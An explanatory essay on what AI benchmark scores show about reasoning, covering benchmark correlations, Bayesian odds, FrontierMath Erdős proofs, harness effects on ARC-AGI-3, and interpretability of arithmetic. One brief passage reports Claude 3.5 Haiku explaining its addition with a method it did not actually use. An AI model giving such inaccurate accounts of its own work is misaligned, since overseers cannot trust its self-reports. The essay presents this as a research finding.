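In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of validity in the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They compared how each benchmark ranked the models. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure knowledge, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. But the rankings often agreed as closely across the two groups as within them.

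They found the same pattern in models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted which questions a model would get right, first from a single ability score per model and then from a separate score for each benchmark. They evaluated the predictions by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. So the data gave no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning test from another.

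Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests. A shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

The reasoning benchmarks may still measure reasoning despite these results, because models with more training may both know more and reason better. Similarly, older children in a primary school tend to be better at both running and reading, so the two rankings will look alike even though the skills are different. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability of this kind could explain much of the agreement.

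The agreement also counts somewhat against Fodor, because a model's rank on one benchmark helps predict its rank on another. But developers may be optimizing for both benchmarks, and a high rank doesn't show that a model is reliable.

### How much should a score change the odds?

One way to judge a score is to compare how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose a model either has a general skill or relies on shortcuts. By Bayes' rule,

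P(skill | high score) / P(shortcuts | high score) = [P(high score | skill) / P(high score | shortcuts)] × [P(skill) / P(shortcuts)].

The last ratio is the odds before the test. Suppose those odds are even, and the skill would yield a high score 90% of the time. If shortcuts would yield a high score 60% of the time, the score multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so the probability of skill rises from 50% to 60%. If shortcuts would yield a high score 5% of the time, the score multiplies the odds by 18, and the probability rises to about 95%.

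| Chance of a high score from shortcuts | Probability of skill, starting from 50% | Probability of skill, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 75% | 43% |
| 5% | 95% | 82% |

The model's score is equally high in every row, but the score that a model without the skill would get varies. Most benchmark reports don't give that second score, though a simple predictor can provide a rough estimate. The random forest scored 87% on CLADDER, for example, so a language model's 93.5% should barely change the odds that it has the skill.

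High scores on several benchmarks help only if the benchmarks don't share the same weakness. If high scores on ten independent tests each multiplied the odds that a model has the skill by 1.5, together they would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 50% to 98%. But if one clue predicts the answers on all ten, a model that passes the first test will probably pass the rest, so the other nine scores add almost no evidence of skill.

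A model may use both skill and shortcuts. For example, it may have a method that works on short problems but rely on statistical clues for long ones, as BERT may have done with logic puzzles. A good set of tests would then show which problems the method works on.

### An answer that nobody knew

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems written by expert mathematicians, who keep most of them private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's leading model in September 2026, claims a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level, and says this is as much as the test can measure.

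FrontierMath's problems are kept private, so a model is less likely to have memorised them. The answers are numbers, so a model can't eliminate options. But Fodor objected to the benchmark in 2025 because only the final answer counts. A model could work out a few small cases, guess the general formula and get the right number without being able to prove the formula. He also noted that OpenAI had helped to fund the benchmark and held at least some of the solutions. These concerns make a shortcut more likely than the difficulty of the problems suggests, though guessing a formula for a research-level problem would take considerable skill.

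Open problems rule out more shortcuts, because a model learns a shortcut from examples that have answers, and an open problem has no answer in any training set. A model might have learned that conjectures of a certain kind usually turn out to be false. That could help it guess whether a new conjecture is true, but wouldn't give the model a proof.

A proof also has to be right at every step. Suppose a proof has 100 steps with ten plausible choices at each, only one of which leads to the end. Choosing at random would succeed, on average, once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If someone told the model after each choice whether it was on the right path, it would need at most 1,000 tries. Proof-checking software can't do this, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. A model that finds the proof must be very good at recognising which steps are promising, which it can't do using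 a crude clue like the word "nobody".

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test of this kind. The test has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

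GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, and Astra solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

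Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so it probably didn't solve those two through a lucky search. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. The number of solved problems has since grown. Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI, by October 29, 2026.

The Lean requirement could make these scores too low. Epoch AI gives the example of an earlier AI proof about distances between points. The ordinary version took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the ordinary version could cite.

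### What the new proofs leave open

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous unsolved problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. They expect most solutions in their set to need important new ideas, since mathematicians have worked on most of the problems for decades, but they can't guarantee it. Solving a problem by adapting a known method still looks like reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that a model could invent a method when the known ones fail.

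It can also be hard to know whether a problem is still unsolved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing solutions in published papers that the website listing the problems had missed.

Adamczewski and Bloom also cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that AI companies announce successes but not failures. Without the number of attempts, nobody can work out a success rate. Tao also noted that companies often don't disclose how much the work cost or how much human experts helped.

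OpenAI has since partly answered this complaint. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure. If each family settled one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, though a family may cover more than one problem and the problems surely varied in difficulty. Even at that rate, producing hundreds of new results would be far beyond a model that only matched answers to surface features.

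Not all of these results are secure. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others.

Even a proof that passes in Lean may not prove what people think it does, so a mathematician must check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different proof.

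High benchmark results are limited evidence of how reliable a model is elsewhere. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes AI's contributions to mathematics as an "existence proof", meaning that they show AI can make such contributions. They don't show how often it will. A model that succeeds once in three attempts is very useful with a proof checker, which rejects the failures. Without a checker, the user receives a wrong answer two times out of three and may not notice.

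Skill at research mathematics may not carry over even to easier questions. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. But it did much worse than the random forest on CLADDER's questions about collider bias. OpenAI may have given the model much more time for the conjecture, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model's best proof doesn't show that it will reason well about a misleading medical statistic.

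### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the same model on the same private games.

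The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, Astra had to decide which notes to carry forward as it played. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features that OpenAI had designed for the model. The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is within a row of this table.

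| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither harness gave Astra the rules of a game. The same model worked them out when the harness preserved more of its earlier reasoning, so the lower scores don't show that it was unable to. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. A model using blind trial and error would have needed many more actions.

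A score like this measures the whole setup, including the model, the harness and the reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including TNW's own, that overlooked this. They compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

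ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real problems.

### Two words that switch on reasoning

A much smaller change to the setup can affect a score almost as much. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave models without post-training the first two tokens of an answer and let them write the rest. Starting Olmo-3-7B's answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy on 500 maths problems from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

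The opening contains no information about the problem. It works because of a correlation in the training data, where "Okay" began 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late stage of training. To confirm this, Wang and colleagues repeated part of that training with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. When answers started with "Chicken", the retrained model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. On one problem, the model trained on the unedited data responded to "Chicken" by inventing a question about chicken nuggets.

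The link between "Okay" and careful work is arbitrary, and a model that depends on it is fragile. But the word only triggers the calculations. It contains no information about whether the answer is 12 or 15, so the model still has to calculate correctly. The same response can therefore depend on both an accidental correlation and a working method.

### Can partial heuristics add up to reasoning?

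Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see how it gets an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several language models answer short arithmetic questions. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and make matching answers more likely. No single pattern determines the answer, but together the patterns explain most of the models' accuracy. The researchers did not find the method that children learn at school.

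Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. If the estimate narrows the sum to a number from 88 to 97, the last digit is enough to determine the answer, because only 95 ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, its explanation described the usual method of carrying the one, so the explanation was poor evidence of what it had done.

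Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on which numbers it works for. Combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is close enough to leave only one candidate with that digit. It fails when the numbers are so large that several candidates remain. The school method works on numbers of any length, so testing models on longer numbers would help show which method they use. Under Fodor's definition, only the school method clearly counts as reasoning. But a definition that excludes every partial method would also exclude much of what people do when they add in their heads.

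People's logical judgements also depend on more than logic. Consider two arguments:

- All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. So penguins are birds.
- All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. So crocodiles are birds.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, because other animals may lay eggs too. The first is easier to accept because its conclusion is true, an effect psychologists call belief bias. *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models on several kinds of logic problem. People and models both did better when the logically correct answer was also believable.

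GPT-4's preference for likely sentences when it decoded a cipher resembles belief bias in people. In both cases, what is usually true affects an answer that should depend only on the problem. People with this bias can still follow a proof, so a model that sometimes relies on correlations may also be able to reason.

The comparison is limited because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. A person who accepts the penguin argument can usually see the problem once someone mentions crocodiles. A fair test of a model would therefore also check whether it can correct itself after a counterexample and then avoid the mistake in arguments about other subjects.

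### What evidence would justify the claim?

The evidence that a model has a method which works beyond the test can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. **A high score on a public benchmark.** Memorised answers, shortcuts and real skill can all produce this.
2. **A high score on new items from the same source.** This rules out memorised answers but not shortcuts.
3. **A high score where known shortcuts fail.** A simple predictor should do no better than chance on the test. Subtler shortcuts may remain.
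4. **The right response to changes.** The model's answer should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. This should hold across many topics and on problems longer than those in training.
5. **Checked solutions to new problems.** Someone should choose the problems in advance, check each complete solution and report every attempt.
6. **A mechanism that matches the behaviour.** Researchers should be able to find an intermediate result inside the model, change it, and see the final answer change as the method predicts.

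The order of the standards depends somewhat on the claim. Solving one open problem is excellent evidence that a model can reason about that kind of mathematics, but correct responses to thousands of small changes are better evidence that it does so reliably. Epoch AI's test of GPT-6 Astra comes close to the fifth standard in one area of mathematics. Researchers have so far met the sixth mainly for small operations, such as adding two short numbers.
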